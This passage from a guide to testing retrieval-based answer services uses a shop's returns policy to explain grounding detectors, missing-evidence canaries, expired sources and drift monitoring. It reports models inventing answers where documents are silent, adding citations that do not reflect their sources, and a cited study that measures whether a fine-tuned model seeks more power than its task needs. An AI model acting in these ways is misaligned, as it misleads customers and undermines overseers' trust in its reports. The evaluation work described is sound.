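| Check and where it was tested | Recall | False positive rate | Ungrounded answers flagged | Grounded answers flagged | Precision at the shop |
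|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B detector (RAGTruth) | 78% | 10% | 392 | 952 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge (HaluEval) | 67% | 7% | 335 | 665 | 34% |
| Entailment ensemble (HaluEval) | 93% | 57% | 466 | 5,415 | 8% |
| HALO's matching (RAGTruth) | 84% | 64% | 421 | 6,050 | 7% |

The Llama detector's precision drops from 81% on RAGTruth to 29% at the shop, although its recall and false positive rate are the same in both places. The last two checks would each send around 6,000 answers a month to the reviewers. At a precision of 7% or 8%, reading the flagged answers would be worth the money only if reviewers caught most of the errors.

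F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all of RAGTruth, but only about 0.40 on the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo responses, roughly a tenth of which were ungrounded. If a vendor quotes only precision, F1 or accuracy, the shop should ask for the recall, the false positive rate and the share of test answers that were ungrounded.

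Recall and false positive rate can also change, because the shop's answers differ from those in RAGTruth in topic, length and style, and come from a newer model. The rough ranking of the methods carries over best, provided the test used them as the shop would. A good LLM judge or a trained detector will probably do better on the shop's answers than embedding similarity or matching alone, but these tests don't show whether the judge or the detector would do better there.

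The shop can find out by labelling its own answers, though measuring recall takes more labels than measuring the false positive rate. Suppose staff label 400 randomly chosen answers and find 20 ungrounded ones. If the check wrongly flags 38 of the 380 grounded answers, its actual false positive rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to plan the reviewers' workload. If it catches 16 of the 20 ungrounded answers, its actual recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. To estimate recall to within about ten percentage points either way, the shop would need around 60 ungrounded answers, which means labelling roughly 1,200 answers.

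## Tests of whole retrieval systems

Tests of detectors start with an answer already paired with a passage. In a live service, software also has to find the passage, the passage has to be right, and the answer has to suit the person who asked. A perfect grounding check would flag every claim the retrieved passages don't support and nothing else. At the shop, it would stop answers B and D but let through C, which leaves out the rule on opened items, and E, which copies the expired policy.

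To find errors like these, researchers ask the whole system questions, let it search on its own, and judge its answers against something other than the passages it found.

### When the right passage is not retrieved

The shop's policy has two sentences. If the software that splits documents into chunks cuts between them, the retriever may fetch only "Unopened items may be returned within 30 days for a refund." A model that sticks to this passage will write answer C. The passage supports every claim in that answer, so the perfect check passes it, even though the search failed to fetch the rest of the policy.

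Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, examined whether good retrieval and grounded answers go together. They ran a factorial study, varying the settings of eight parts of a RAG system together in planned combinations. These parts included the embedding model, the chunking method and the reranker (software that re-sorts the search results). They scored retrieval with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results. They scored groundedness with the Ragas faithfulness metric, using GPT-5.1 as the judge.

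Retrieval and groundedness scores were practically uncorrelated across the 113 configurations that had both (r = −0.01). Seven configurations retrieved well but gave poorly grounded answers, and six did the reverse. Retrieval scores depended most on the embedding model and on any text added to the chunks before indexing, while groundedness scores depended most on how the software rewrote the question and on whether an extra step filtered or verified the evidence.

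The result is weaker than it looks because each point is an average for a whole configuration. Levy and colleagues measured retrieval on 93 questions and groundedness on 56 different ones, so the study can't show what happens to a particular answer when the search misses its passage. When they split the groundedness scores by benchmark, the correlations stayed between −0.05 and 0.10. But they paired each benchmark's groundedness score with the same overall retrieval score, which could hide a link within one subject area.

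Noise in the scores would also pull the correlation towards zero. When Claude Opus 4.7 rescored 220 examples, its scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's. Even without noise, with 113 points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.18. The study still makes a strong link between the averages unlikely, which is reason enough not to use one score in place of the other.

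In the same study, enlarging the collection from 25,000 to 200,000 documents lowered the standard configuration's retrieval score from 0.877 to 0.789. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 16.3% to 9.3%, while groundedness rose slightly, from 0.767 to 0.793. Exact matching is a strict measure, and with so few questions the drop probably amounts to about three answers. Still, Levy and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that if the passages and the answer both become vaguer, the answer can agree with the passages better while giving the customer less information.

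Buyers should also be careful when comparing two designs by their groundedness scores. A configuration with extra verification steps scored 0.911, against 0.739 for the standard one, but the two used different prompts for writing answers. When Levy and colleagues changed only the prompt on matched runs, groundedness rose by 0.16 to 0.18, which is about the whole difference between the two designs.

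To test retrieval on its own, the shop's staff can write down which passages each test question needs and count how often the retriever returns all of them. For the headphones question, it must return both sentences. When an answer is wrong, they can paste in the right passages by hand and ask again. If the new answer is right, the error came from retrieval.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

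Sometimes no passage in the source answers the question. The shop's policy doesn't mention postage, so any definite answer to "Do I have to pay for return postage?" must come from the model's training or be a guess. A perfect grounding check would flag such an answer, though an ordinary accuracy test might count it as correct.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products on 1,000 short factual questions. The team collected one web page for each question and loaded the same 1,000 pages into every product. For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. The team kept those pages and used the questions as "knowledge-gap canaries", to which the only acceptable response was to decline. Each product received every question three times in August 2026, which makes 54 canary trials per product. Three LLM judges from different companies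 graded the answers by majority vote and were not told which product had produced each answer.

| System | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it answered | Declined | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's file search with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
| Google's File Search with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) |
| CustomGPT.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |
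| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 34.0% | 16.0% | Not applicable |

Google's product had the highest accuracy and by far the worst canary rate. The fault doesn't show in the accuracy score partly because models have memorized many public facts. Of Google's 53 canary answers, 33 were correct, and each counted as a success. Those lucky answers account for nearly half of Google's two-point lead over OpenAI. Accuracy also scores declining the same as a wrong answer, so never declining can only raise a system's score.

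Do Rosario and colleagues propose a different score:

Q = share correct − 4 × share wrong

Declining scores 0, and any answer to a canary counts as wrong, even a true one. If a system has a chance p of being right, answering scores p − 4 × (1 − p) on average, so it beats declining only when p is above 0.8. On this measure, OpenAI's product scored highest at 0.862, followed by Google's at 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's at 0.767. CustomGPT.ai's product scored lower because it declined many questions that the documents answered.

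All three members of the team work for CustomGPT.ai. It is somewhat reassuring that they published their logs and that their own product came last of the three on their main score. The set-up also unintentionally put their product at a disadvantage. The OpenAI and Google products had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's platform had no place for one. Google's product answered 53 of the 54 canaries despite this instruction.

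Eighteen questions are enough to distinguish 98% from 17%, but not 17% from 22%, a difference of one question. Every model ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and a usage limit kept the team from testing Google's larger Pro model, so the Google result describes one configuration. The same habit seems likely to produce invented facts when the documents are private and the model has no correct fact to recall, as Do Rosario and colleagues expect, but they didn't test this.

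Google's product gave 70 wrong answers to ordinary questions, whose answers were in the documents, and CustomGPT.ai's gave 64. All of Google's wrong answers and 98% of CustomGPT.ai's came with retrieved sources, so a customer can't take a link under an answer as a sign that the answer is right.

A shop can write canaries about postage, gift cards, price matching or anything else its documents don't cover. If the service declines 60 out of 60, its true rate of answering such questions is probably below 5%. With only 18 questions, declining all of them would show only that the rate is probably below about 15%. The test also needs ordinary questions, because a service that declined everything would otherwise pass. Somebody has to check the list whenever the documents change, since a new page on gift cards would turn a canary into an ordinary question.

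### Partly covered questions and missing conditions

Customers often ask several things at once, and the documents may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this in a small pilot. One question asks whether a visa holder must pay the UK health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered too. If the reference material covers only the first and third parts, a model might guess that healthcare is free for the whole family. The pilot paired each of five such questions with six versions of the material, making 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times.

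An LLM judged each part of every answer separately. Mohammadi then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same responses. "Instructed" in the table means that the prompt included two extra sentences telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover something.

| Model and prompt | Gaps filled with unsupported claims: Haiku judge | The same: Sonnet judge | Covered parts with an added claim: Haiku judge | The same: Sonnet judge |
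|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 71% | 85% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 90% | 93% | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 0% | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 6% | 9% | 8% | 19% |

The instruction almost eliminated invented answers to the uncovered parts. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No". A perfect grounding check would flag both, because "most" doesn't entail "all", but the gap between the two judges shows that such errors are hard for real judges to detect. The choice of judge also determined whether the models differed. With the default prompt, Haiku as judge scored its own answers 10 percentage points above Llama's on the share of parts handled correctly, and that lead disappeared when Sonnet was the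 judge.

In a separate experiment, Mohammadi ran the Ragas faithfulness score on twenty earlier responses that he had labelled by hand. All twenty scored below 1, including the five he had judged clean, and no threshold separated those five from the rest. Ragas counted advice, simple arithmetic and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. If any score below 1 counts as a flag, Ragas flagged every response, so it matched his labels only on the 15 he had not judged clean. A shop that wants its service to admit when it lacks information would have to exempt such statements from the check, which would otherwise hold those answers back.

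These are small numbers. One person wrote the material, the rules for judging and the hand labels, and both judges come from the same company. In the last round of labelling, Mohammadi agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 of 30 parts and with the Sonnet judge on 22. When he reread the parts, he found mistakes in his own labels and in the judges'. The rates in the table could easily be quite inaccurate, but the instruction changed gap-filling by much too large an amount for labelling errors to explain.

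The pilot's rules would also pass answer C if the retriever fetched only the sentence on unopened items. Mohammadi accepts silence about any part of a question that the retrieved text doesn't cover, so C would get full marks for both groundedness and restraint. That rule makes sense for testing whether a model makes things up, but for a customer who has opened her headphones, "I couldn't find the rule for opened items" is a much better answer than saying nothing about them.

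Groundedness scores can also lead a team to leave conditions out. Levy and colleagues had the same model answer 50 questions under three prompts that differed only in what they said about length. Average groundedness was 0.823 for one-sentence answers, 0.862 with no length instruction and 0.644 for detailed answers. A longer answer has more claims that can fail the check. A team that picks its prompt by this score will avoid detailed answers, although those have the most room for conditions.

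A completeness check has to start from what the customer needs to know, because the retrieved passages may be incomplete. Breeden's list of assertions does this, but it should also record whether the answer marks each missing item as unknown or omits it without notice.

### Rules applied to the wrong person

An answer can state a rule correctly and still be wrong for the person who asked. If the customer writes "I tried these headphones on and they hurt my ears," answer C gives her a real rule about unopened items, which doesn't apply to her. A grounding check that compares only the answer with the policy won't detect the error, because the fact that makes the answer wrong is in her message.

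Government services have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the rule can depend on who you are and where you live. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 questions and expected answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website. Each question comes from an invented person with a given age, income and home region. In the published tests, seven models each answered 7,355 of the questions, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500. None of the eleven had retrieval, so they answered from what they had learned in training.

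The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit behind the study, gives several examples of misapplied rules. Qwen3-32B gave a pregnant woman an answer that wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without checking the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. Retrieval would not necessarily have prevented these errors. If the retriever had fetched a page with the general rule but missed the exception for Scotland, the wrong answer about the grant could still have been fully grounded in that page.

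Majithia and colleagues graded answers against expected answers written in advance for each person, rather than directly against the government's pages. They explain that one page may give separate rules for people under 18 and for people who aren't British citizens, so a judge using the page would first have to work out which conditions fit the person asking.

Their score combines the share of an answer's claims that the expected answer supports with a measure of completeness:

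completeness = supported claims in the answer / facts in the expected answer, capped at 1

Most answers scored well, but a minority scored very poorly. These pulled GPT-5.2's mean score down to 0.810, compared with a median of 0.956. With no examples in the prompt, no model declined more than 1.4% of the questions. This pattern is awkward for a public service because readers have no sign that a bad answer is bad.

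The completeness formula counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover. Suppose the expected answer for the shop contains three facts: 30 days, a refund, and exchange only for opened items. If a judge splits C into "30 days", "refund" and "unopened items only" and finds all three supported, C gets full marks for completeness even though it doesn't mention exchanges.

The absolute scores also look generous. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest mean score, 0.873, although its answers made on average 16.6 more claims than the expected answers, which are only about 500 characters long. To give a score that high, the judge must have found support for about three quarters of the claims. The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, was probably lenient.

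Shopping tests with web search turned on show that a model's ability to meet a customer's requirements can differ greatly from its ability to stay grounded. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) gave ten models requests from invented people, such as a school concierge in Halifax who wants two gaming laptops for under 800 Canadian dollars. For shopping and gaming requests, an LLM judge first checked whether the response met each requirement. If it did, and the requirement depended on a fact from the web, the judge then checked whether the web sources supported the claim.

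GPT-5.1 passed 70.8% of these grounding checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0%, the highest and lowest scores among the ten models. Gemini 3 Pro did 27.6 percentage points worse on requirements with a grounding check than on requirements overall, while Claude Opus 4.5 did 12 points better. Gemini's responses often looked right for the customer but relied on prices or links that the sources didn't support. The models date from November 2025 and all their makers have released newer ones, so the ranking is probably out of date. The checks cover only claims that had already met a requirement, so the 38% doesn't apply to everything Gemini wrote.

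Staff can catch misapplied rules by asking the same question several times with one detail changed. For the headphones, the customer might say the box is still sealed, say she has tried them on, or mention neither. The service should offer a refund in the first case and an exchange in the second. In the third, it should give both rules or ask which case applies. If all three messages get the same reply and it covers only one case, the service isn't using the customer's details. Staff can test region, age and date of purchase the same way.

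### Wrong, expired and contradictory sources

Answer E gives 14 days because the retriever fetched last year's policy. A grounding check treats the retrieved passage as true, and a model that follows its passages more closely will repeat an expired policy more reliably. Some tests reward this behaviour. *FaithEval* (Ming et al., 2024) includes passages that contradict the facts and checks whether the model still follows them. An organisation needs the model to follow its documents when they are right and the model's memory is wrong, but this offers no protection when the documents are wrong.

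Legal research tools can give wrong answers even when they draw on a well-kept collection. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 legal questions. The tools all used retrieval, which the companies had advertised as a remedy for invented cases. Between 17% and 33% of the answers, depending on the tool, were wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. One tool described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. The case is real and did set that standard, so an answer that reports it faithfully would pass even a perfect grounding check.

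The products have changed since 2024, so their rates from that year are out of date, but the mechanism remains. A legal database has good reasons to keep overruled cases, just as the shop has good reasons to keep last year's policy for customers who bought under it, so the retriever must identify which version applies.

Telling the model to decline when unsure is unlikely to solve this. Setiawan (2026), whose experiments Mohammadi summarises, found that such an instruction worked well for small models when they lacked evidence, but not when the evidence was misleading. Zhang and Wu (2026), also in Mohammadi's review, report that models answer too readily when their sources conflict. These findings fit the shop's case, where the model may detect that a passage is missing but last year's policy looks like a valid answer.

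Expiry dates are the most direct remedy. Every document gets an owner and a date after which the retriever may not use it until the owner confirms it. To test this, the shop can put the 14-day policy back into a copy of its collection, mark it as expired and ask twenty differently worded questions about returns. Any answer that mentions 14 days is a failure. Expiry dates only help if somebody sets them, and a policy that the shop changes early will be outdated before its expiry date.

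Contradictions between current documents need a different check, which the shop can run before any customer asks. Software finds passages about the same subject, an entailment classifier looks for pairs that can't both be true, and the documents' owners decide which passage to correct. This check will miss a mistake that appears in only one document, because nothing in the collection contradicts it. The shop could find such a mistake by comparing the policy with what its staff do at the returns desk.

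The expected answers in a test set also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues predict that theirs will do so almost as soon as they are published, because gov.uk changes constantly. A service tested against old answers would be marked wrong for giving the new rule and right for giving the old one. The shop should therefore record which version of the policy each expected answer came from, and review the answer whenever that policy changes.

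### Citations added afterwards

A model may produce "30 days" from memory and then cite the shop's policy because the policy happens to match. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the result a "misleading facade of credibility".

A model that already knows the answer may cite any passage that contains the right words, even if the passage is about something else. To test for this, Wallat and colleagues planted the answer in an otherwise irrelevant passage and checked whether the model cited it. They found that up to 57% of citations failed to reflect what the model had relied on. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the experiment with a control that the original lacked, so the 57% is best treated as provisional. The paper also notes that the developers of three open search agents, models trained to search while they reason, reported how good the answers were but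 not whether the citations reflected what the agents had used.

This error is the least urgent of those here because it does no harm until the policy changes. The worst case is when the policy changes but the retriever still supplies the old version. The model's memory and the retrieved passage then both contain the same wrong figure, and nothing in the answer or its citation looks suspicious.

To find out whether an answer came from the source or from the model's memory, the shop has to change the source and ask again, because the text would be the same either way. Staff could change the period from 30 days to an unusual number, such as 37, in a copy of the collection and repeat the question. An answer that still gives 30 days came from memory. They could also delete the policy, which turns the headphones question into a canary. Both tests are easy to run on numbers and dates but harder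 to apply to general advice, where a person has to decide whether a reworded answer reflects the edit.

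## Measuring change over time

A service can pass every test at launch and still give answers that depart from its approved source a few months later, even if nobody at the organisation has changed it. To detect this, the organisation has to keep repeating its measurements and know how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

### What can change after launch

The company that hosts the model may replace it, store its weights less precisely to save money, or move it to other hardware. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes from outside by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which customers reach a hosted model) every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible first token. These probabilities fluctuate between calls, so the team counted a shift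 as a change only if it was far outside the endpoint's usual range.

The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected freely downloadable models, which customers might expect to stay the same, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. A shift in how a model continues the letter "x" is a cheap signal that the shop should rerun its tests, though it doesn't show that the model's answers about returns got worse.

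Many endpoints don't return these probabilities. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead compare the replies to a fixed set of prompts, using 800 short requests per check. They tested this on a model they hosted themselves, changing one thing at a time. The first check after each change detected a new model family, version, numerical precision or serving software, but a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. On a live service, one provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper method, tested on 131 endpoints. It uses prompts for which the model gives two next tokens almost equal probability, so a small change alters the output.

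An edited prompt can do as much damage as a new model. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Somebody at the shop might cut the number of retrieved passages from five to three to save money, and lose the passage containing the sentence about opened items.

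The documents and the customers' questions also change, and the judge that scores the answers may change too. Even an unchanged judge can get worse. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people may fall when new kinds of cases or new policies arrive.

### Holding everything else fixed

Two sets of answers are useful for monitoring. The first comes from a fixed list of questions that software reruns on a schedule, as *ChatLog* (2023) did daily and monthly with ChatGPT. The second is a random sample of live answers, which covers what customers ask. If the live sample gets worse while the fixed set stays steady, the most likely cause is a change in what customers ask.

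To separate the other causes, the shop should save the question, the passages, the prompt, the settings, the model version and the score with each answer. If something seems wrong in December, staff can then compare December's records with September's one part at a time.

| What may have changed | Test | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Have today's judge rescore September's answers | Answers and human labels |
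| Model | Send today's model September's complete prompts | Questions, passages, instructions, judge |
| Instructions | Run the old and new instructions | Questions, passages, model, judge |
| Retrieval settings | Search with the old and new settings | Questions and documents |
| Documents | Search September's copy and today's | Questions and retrieval settings |

Staff should test the judge first, because some of the other tests rely on its scores. If the provider has withdrawn September's model, its saved answers are the only record of how it behaved.

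Changing one part at a time can still miss a fault that appears only when parts change together. In 2023, telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy on one mathematical task from 59.6% to 84.0%, but made no difference to the June version's accuracy. When a new version comes out, the shop should therefore test its old and new prompts on both versions while the old one is still available.

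### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of a changing model, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But the test used only prime numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that, whether or not a number was prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost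 any ability.

Chen and colleagues' current version uses 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and the March model still does much better. Some of that advantage may come from easy cases, such as numbers ending in 0 or 5. The critics had avoided these cases by leaving out every number with a factor below 30.

The results on computer code also depend on the measure. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that wasn't code, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. The model had got better at programming, but software that ran its output directly would have broken.

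Formatting also affected results on the task closest to RAG, in which a system searched Wikipedia to answer questions. GPT-4's exact-match rate rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had not followed the format that the surrounding software required. The shop should count formatting failures separately from ungrounded answers, because the two need different fixes.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, with some becoming right and others becoming wrong.

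### Variation between identical runs

A model can give different replies to the same question even when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, from January 2026, sent five types of prompts to gpt-4o-mini and a small Llama model, repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times. At temperature 0, the number of distinct replies divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. Over 30 runs, a ratio of 0.24 means about seven different wordings. Small changes to the prompts raised the ratios to 0.57 and 0.27, and at temperature 0.7 almost every reply was different.

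These figures measure differences in wording, whether or not the meaning changes. "You have 30 days" and "The limit is 30 days" count as two distinct replies, and so do "30 days" and "60 days". The shop needs to repeat the experiment with its own grounding check, running the fixed questions twice on the same day and counting how many verdicts differ.

Chen and colleagues compared run-to-run variation with change between versions of GPT-3.5 on one task, an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the opinions changed, far more than run-to-run variation alone would explain.

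*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) makes this comparison a formal part of measurement. The paper concerns dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being stopped, rather than groundedness, but the statistics apply to both. Every model answered every question twice. On one set of 180 questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although the true difference was zero.

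Kaplan also separated the variability due to the AI scorer from the variability in the models' answers. The scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the total, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer. The added questions would have to be new ones rather than rewordings, because answers to the same question tend to agree. The 180 questions were really 30, each worded six ways, so they carried less information than 180 separate questions would have.

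### How large a change can the shop detect?

Suppose staff label 400 randomly chosen live answers each week. They find 16 ungrounded answers in the first week (4%) and 32 in the second (8%). The overall rate is 48 out of 800, or 6%, and the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such samples, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0168

The observed difference is 4 percentage points, or about 2.4 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time, so the shop should look for a cause. The size of the rise is much less certain and could plausibly be from 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points.

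A smaller rise would usually go unnoticed. If the true rate went from 4% to 5%, the expected difference would be about 0.7 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level would miss it about nine times in ten.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the one a test would catch 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 400 answers a week and a starting rate of 4%, the smallest detectable change is a rise to about 9%. Catching a rise to 5% equally often would take about 6,700 labelled answers in each sample, almost three times as many as the shop sends in a week.

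Comparing the new week with the previous twelve weeks combined takes no extra work. If the rate jumps from 4% to 8%, this comparison raises the chance of catching it from about two in three to about nine in ten. A slow decline is harder to see this way because the earlier weeks already include part of it.

The fixed questions also give more precision for the same amount of labelling. Suppose 400 of them go from 16 ungrounded answers to 32, with 21 answers becoming ungrounded and 5 becoming grounded. The 374 questions with unchanged verdicts drop out of the calculation:

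(21 − 5) / √(21 + 5) = 3.1 standard errors

But the fixed set can't reveal a problem with a product that nobody had thought of when writing the questions.

When a comparison finds no clear change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. This bound is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval of the difference. If the shop's second sample had 18 ungrounded answers instead of 32, the bound would be just under 3 percentage points either way. A finding of "no significant change" would then be compatible with a true rise from 4% to nearly 7%.

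The bound also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and measured how often the model declined to seek more power or resources than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, the rate was within 3 points of that of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. If the shop shortens its model's reasoning to save money, it can't rely on earlier results.

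### Testing many metrics every week

A dashboard might test 20 independent metrics each week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In a week when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even a single metric tested weekly would probably give a false alarm within a year.

The shop could divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the 20 metrics, but each metric would then need a difference of about 3 standard errors to raise an alarm. The jump from 4% to 8% in the two weekly samples would be too small. It is better to choose one or two metrics in advance to trigger alarms, and use the others to help find the cause. Labelling a second sample after an alarm also rules out most false alarms.

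Tracking too few metrics can hide a local problem. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single overall monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate monitors for each topic did. A sensible compromise for the shop would be one trigger for all answers and another for its riskiest topics.

Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing more metrics does. Li describes a common practice of rerunning a test at the 5% significance level each time a new result arrives. On data where nothing had changed, this gave a false alarm in 75% of runs.

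Li's alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each result multiplies the score by a number that averages no more than 1 while nothing has changed. If nothing ever changes, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often somebody checks it. Watching five metrics for both rises and falls takes ten such scores, so the threshold rises to 200 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 1 in 20.

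### When the judge changes

To keep scores comparable, the shop should pin the judge, which means using one dated version with fixed instructions and settings. Even then, the model behind a fixed name can change, and providers eventually retire old versions.

To detect a changed judge, Li's method has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers with human labels. Because the set is fixed, a shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini version to another, the method correctly identified a judge change in all 60 runs. Stricter scoring instructions were harder to identify because the lower scores also looked like a decline in the service, but the method still attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. If the judge and service alarms go off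 close together, the rule is to suspect the judge. The service may have changed too, so the shop would need to recheck it after correcting the judge.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that a newer judge is stricter. They had old and new versions from three model families score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient, and the new Gemma version was perhaps slightly stricter. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals. With scores that uniform, almost any threshold would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. The same version could distinguish good from bad in code reviews, so a judge needs testing on the kind of text it will score.

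Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 calls before switching judges. If most scores fall on one value, the team shouldn't use the new judge. If the new judge ranks the answers in a different order, the team should rescore the old answers. If all the scores have only moved up or down together, recalibration is enough. The cut-offs are tentative, because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing much of their data.

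An unchanged judge needs human checks too. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service whose human raters assessed about 300 outputs a week, favouring newer items. The team kept the previous scoring instructions in case it needed them again. During a large live trial, the judge's agreement with people never fell far enough to require retuning, yet the raters repeatedly found faults that the agreement score did not reveal. Favouring new items is a good way to find problems, but the shop would need a purely random sample, or suitable weights, to estimate its overall error rate.

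### Trying a change on a few customers

The shop can measure the effect of its own changes before most customers see them. Răduță and colleagues recommend testing a new version on a fixed set of cases, then sending it about 10% of live traffic. If the results get worse, the service automatically goes back to the old version. Their worked example uses an invented insurer, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how well it works.

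Unlike a comparison of one month with the next, a live trial runs both versions at the same time, so a rush of Christmas questions affects both. The shop should assign customers, rather than single messages, to a version at random, so that nobody gets answers from both in one conversation.

The invented insurer tests its changes on fifty cases. At the shop's error rate of 4%, fifty answers would contain about two ungrounded ones, too few to detect even a doubling of that rate. A tenth of the shop's traffic is 1,000 answers a month, so collecting 400 from the new version at that rate would take about 12 days. Comparing those with 400 from the old version would still miss a doubling of the error rate about a third of the time.

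### When a document changes

Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 21 for purchases made on or after 1 November. It will need to do more than upload the new policy.

1. Find the affected answers. Răduță and colleagues' system records which passages went into each answer, so staff could list every reply that used the old policy. They should also search the replies for "30 days", because the model may have answered from memory. Customers who bought after the change and received the old figure need a correction.
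2. Clear stored copies. These include saved replies to common questions, stored search results, summaries of the policy and templates that staff paste into emails. The service shouldn't save new replies until the updated documents are live, or it may store the old answer again.
3. Re-index the documents. Software has to remove the old chunks from general search as well as add the new ones. Switching to a complete new snapshot, as LinkedIn does, avoids a period when both are searchable. The old rule should stay available, with clear dates, for October purchases. Staff also have to correct any other page, such as a gift guide, that repeats the old period.
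4. Retest. Staff first update the expected answers and the judge's list of assertions. They then ask about returns in many different ways, including for headphones bought on 31 October and on 1 November. The service should give 30 days for the first and 21 for the second.

A rewritten document needs a retest even if its rules haven't changed. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, one small open model answered 71.1% of yes/no questions correctly when the passage closely resembled its training text and 12.5% when the passage was least similar. The edited passages still contained the answers. The test left out questions that the model could answer without the passage, which may help explain a score so far below guessing. Rewording probably affects current models much less, but asking the returns questions again takes very little time.

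## Deployed services: published results, complaints and rulings

Few organisations publish figures on how often their live services give wrong answers. Outsiders mostly learn about these errors from the operators' own reports, or from customers whose complaints reached a newspaper or a tribunal. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services from the guidance on the British government's website. Evidence about its performance comes both from its makers, who have described their testing in some detail, and from tax specialists who have tried the finished product.

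### How GOV.UK Chat checks its answers

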